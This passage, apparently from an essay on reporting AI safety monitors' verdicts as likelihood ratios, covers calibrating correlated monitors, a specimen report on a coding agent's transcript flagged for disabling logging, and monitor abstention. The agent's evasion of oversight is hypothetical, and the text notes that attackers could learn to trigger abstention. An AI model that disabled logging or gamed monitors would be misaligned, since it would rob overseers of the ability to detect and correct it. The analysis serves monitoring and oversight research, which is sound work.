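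Explaining likelihood ratios may not help much. In a 2025 experiment by William Thompson and colleagues, participants watched videos of an expert giving voice evidence with a likelihood ratio of 30 or 3,000. Excluding ambiguous answers, only 7 of 232 participants who heard an explanation updated their odds as Bayes' theorem requires, compared with 2 of 272 who heard none. The explanation also made little difference to how many participants committed the prosecutor's fallacy (13% with it, 17% without).

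These results don't necessarily mean that people misunderstood. An answer counted as correct if the participant adopted the expert's ratio, but on Lund and Iyer's account a sensible recipient may discount it. Participants in Thompson's experiment gave more weight to testimony they considered better. In other experiments, people gave the same ratio more weight when it came from DNA than from footwear, perhaps because they doubted footwear evidence could be so strong. Morrison and colleagues therefore recommend asking participants both what they now believe and what the odds would be if they accepted the stated ratio.

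The review concludes that existing research can't show which format works best. Numbers were better at preventing the weak-evidence effect, while words seemed better at preventing the prosecutor's fallacy, though the wording of the researchers' questions may explain that second result. None of the studies tested phrases that keep the form of a ratio, such as "much more probable if the first proposition is true", or measured the responses of groups such as juries.

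A monitor's report could avoid some of these difficulties by printing the probability at a stated base rate, so that readers don't have to calculate it. Evidence from courts gives only limited support for this. When researchers gave participants a ratio of 25 and a chart for converting prior probabilities to posterior ones, the median effective ratios were between 4.1 and 5.4, no better than the 4.5 to 9.0 without the chart. But those participants had to choose a prior and find the right row, whereas reviewers would see the result directly. Unlike jurors, reviewers also read many verdicts, so they can learn how often each kind turns out to be right.

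### Weak evidence is still evidence

The defence attorney's fallacy is to treat weak evidence as no evidence. A lawyer might argue that a blood type shared by 1 person in 1,000 is worthless because 1,000 people in a city of a million have it. But the blood type rules out the other 999,000 people, and other evidence may rule out most of the rest.

The same mistake is easy to make in monitoring because most flags for rare harms are false. Suppose 1 transcript in 10,000 contains an attempt to disable logging, and a monitor reports a ratio of 20. The probability of an attempt is then only 0.2%, which may not justify action. But discarding the result would be wrong, because later independent evidence with a ratio of 50 would raise the combined ratio to 1,000 and the probability to about 9%, which might well justify a review.

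### Combining several monitors

Likelihood ratios can be multiplied only if the pieces of evidence are independent among harmful items and among benign ones. *Phantom Evidence* (Kamitani and Shirakawa, 2026) points out that convincing AI-generated scientific results are correlated when they come from the same model, shortcut or contaminated data, so the total evidence levels off as they accumulate. The same reasoning should apply to monitors. Two monitors trained on the same examples may both have learned that security jargon indicates an attack, and then they will tend to raise the same false alarms.

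Suppose two monitors each flag 90% of attacks and 1% of benign items, so a flag from either has a likelihood ratio of 90. The invented counts below show what might happen if the monitors often make the same mistakes.

| Result | Per 10,000 attacks | Per 10,000 benign items | Actual ratio | Ratio from multiplying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both flag | 8,550 | 80 | 107 | 8,100 |
| Only one flags | 900 | 40 | 22.5 | 9 |
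| Neither flags | 550 | 9,880 | 1/18 | 1/98 |

The second monitor's flag raises the likelihood ratio only from 90 to 107. If 1 item in 10,000 is an attack, an item that both monitors flag has about a 1% chance of being one, but multiplying the two monitors' ratios would give 45%. Multiplying also makes the absence of both flags seem more reassuring than it is, because the monitors miss many of the same attacks.

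The developer can avoid this by calibrating the monitors together. Both monitors score the same labelled items, and logistic regression fits

ln LR = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂

where x₁ and x₂ are the two scores. If the second score mostly repeats the first, the fit takes this into account and the combined ratio rises only a little. This requires enough harmful items to estimate another parameter, and the fit will be wrong if the monitors' errors are more strongly correlated in live traffic than in the calibration data. When a developer can't calibrate monitors together, it would be safer to report their ratios separately with a warning not to multiply them.

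A second model's agreement with a monitor's verdict may add no evidence. Kamitani and Shirakawa use the data-processing inequality, a result from information theory, to argue that polishing or reinterpreting a record can't add information about what it records. If a language model reads only the first monitor's score and summary, its agreement adds no evidence about the transcript, however fluently argued. If it reads the transcript itself, it may find something the first monitor missed.

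### A specimen report

The following report concerns one flagged transcript from a coding agent. All the details and numbers are invented.

| Part of the report | Entry |
|---|---|
| Propositions | H₁: the transcript contains an attempt by the agent to disable logging without permission. H₂: it contains no such attempt. |
| Relevant population | Last month's transcripts of the same agent doing ordinary infrastructure work for customers |
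| Conditions | English, 90,000 tokens, command-line tools, current version of the agent |
| Likelihood ratio | 600. The monitor's score is about 600 times as probable if H₁ is true as if H₂ is true. |
| Cap | The fitted line gave 1,400. The calibration data (40 transcripts with attempts, 2,000 without) don't support a ratio above 600. |
| Other reasonable choices | 450 with a curved calibration method. 45 if the relevant population is limited to tasks that involve maintaining logs. |
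| Probability | About 6%, if 1 in 10,000 such transcripts contains an attempt |
| Validation results | Cllr was 0.31 on separate data. The ratio reached the cap for 12 of 40 transcripts with attempts and 1 of 2,000 without. |
| Mismatch found | The longest validation transcript had 80,000 tokens. Error rates changed little between 40,000 and 80,000 tokens, so the developer judges this difference to be minor. All the transcripts with attempts are synthetic. |
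| Where to look | Commands 212 to 219 contributed most to the score. |
| Not established | That an attempt took place, that the agent meant to evade oversight, or that real attempts score like synthetic ones |

The ratio of 600 counts as "moderately strong" support on the verbal scale, yet about 94 in 100 such transcripts would be harmless. If the reviewer learned that the customer had asked the agent to tidy up old logs, the ratio of 45 would apply instead, and the probability that the transcript is harmful would fall to about 0.4% at the same base rate.

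A reader can check the ratio against the validation results. The rates at the cap are 30% for attempts and 0.05% for benign transcripts, which give a ratio of exactly 600. But the 0.05% comes from a single benign transcript. Adding one imaginary transcript to each possible result, much as in Alice's case, gives a ratio of about 310. By the usual 95% standard, the true rate among benign transcripts could be as high as 0.28%, which would lower the ratio to about 110. The developer could easily narrow this range by testing more benign transcripts, but more realistic examples of attempts would be much harder to get.

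### The same report when the monitor abstains

Now suppose the transcript is in Portuguese and comes from an accounting product the company launched last week. The developer has no matched data for calibration or validation, so the monitor abstains. The numbers are again invented.

| Part of the report | Entry |
|---|---|
| Propositions | The same as above |
| Relevant population | Transcripts of the agent working in the new accounting product |
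| Conditions | Portuguese, 90,000 tokens, accounting tools, current version of the agent |
| Likelihood ratio | None. This does not mean a ratio of 1. |
| Cap and validation results | None for these conditions |
| Mismatch found | The developer has 15 labelled transcripts from this product, none with an attempt. Its rules require at least 20 with attempts. The English data differ in both language and task. |
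| Next step | A reviewer will read the transcript as an unvalidated lead. |
| Abstention rate | 3% of this week's transcripts |
| Not established | Whether this transcript is more or less suspicious than others from the same product |

This report leaves out the raw score because a reader who saw 0.97 beside the word "none" would probably treat it as a 97% chance of harm. The developer should still store the score, because it may become interpretable once labelled Portuguese transcripts are available. The report includes the abstention rate so that readers can notice if abstention has become common, which could mean that the monitor no longer covers much of the traffic or that attackers have learned how to trigger abstention.

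### Who reads the report

An automatic block can use only a small part of the specimen. The software needs the ratio, a threshold for the type of traffic, confirmation that the validation is still current, and a default for abstentions. The argument for a single number is strongest here because software can't weigh a list of caveats. The developer has to account for doubt in the number itself, by shrinking or capping the ratio.

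A human reviewer needs to know where to look and what innocent explanations are common in that kind of work. The probability is more useful to a reviewer than the ratio, because it indicates how often such flags are right. Showing the reviewer the relevant commands before the probability may be best. A reviewer who already knows that the monitor rated the transcript as suspicious may interpret ambiguous commands as suspicious too, and their agreement would then be weaker evidence than it seems.

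An outside authority, such as a court or the police, needs the full report, the transcript and the number of items the monitor searched. At the specimen's rates, a monitor that searched a million harmless transcripts would give about 500 of them the maximum ratio of 600. An investigator who heard about only one of them could easily think it was remarkable.

The authority should also be able to ask for a ratio with different propositions. Some critics of likelihood ratios in criminal trials object that the laboratory chooses the defence's hypothesis. They argue that the ratios usurp the jury's role and conflict with the presumption of innocence. Sallavaci replies in *Algorithms on Trial* that this criticism misunderstands what experts do and what the presumption means. Even if Sallavaci is right, a company that reports one of its users chooses both propositions itself, and the user may not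 know that the report exists.

A likelihood ratio might settle little, as the Tumbler Ridge case shows. OpenAI's reason for not telling the police was that it had seen no credible and imminent planning of violence. That reason concerns the threshold for a referral, which a more precise measure of the flag's strength would not have changed.

Validating a monitor for the proposition that a user will commit violence would also be very hard, because it would require conversations from many people who later did. A developer might be able to validate the monitor for a narrower proposition, such as that a conversation describes a real plan rather than fiction. If the developer referred the user to the police, it could report a ratio for the narrower proposition and state that it had none for the user's future behaviour. The police would have to judge the danger mainly from the conversation and whatever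 else they knew about the person.
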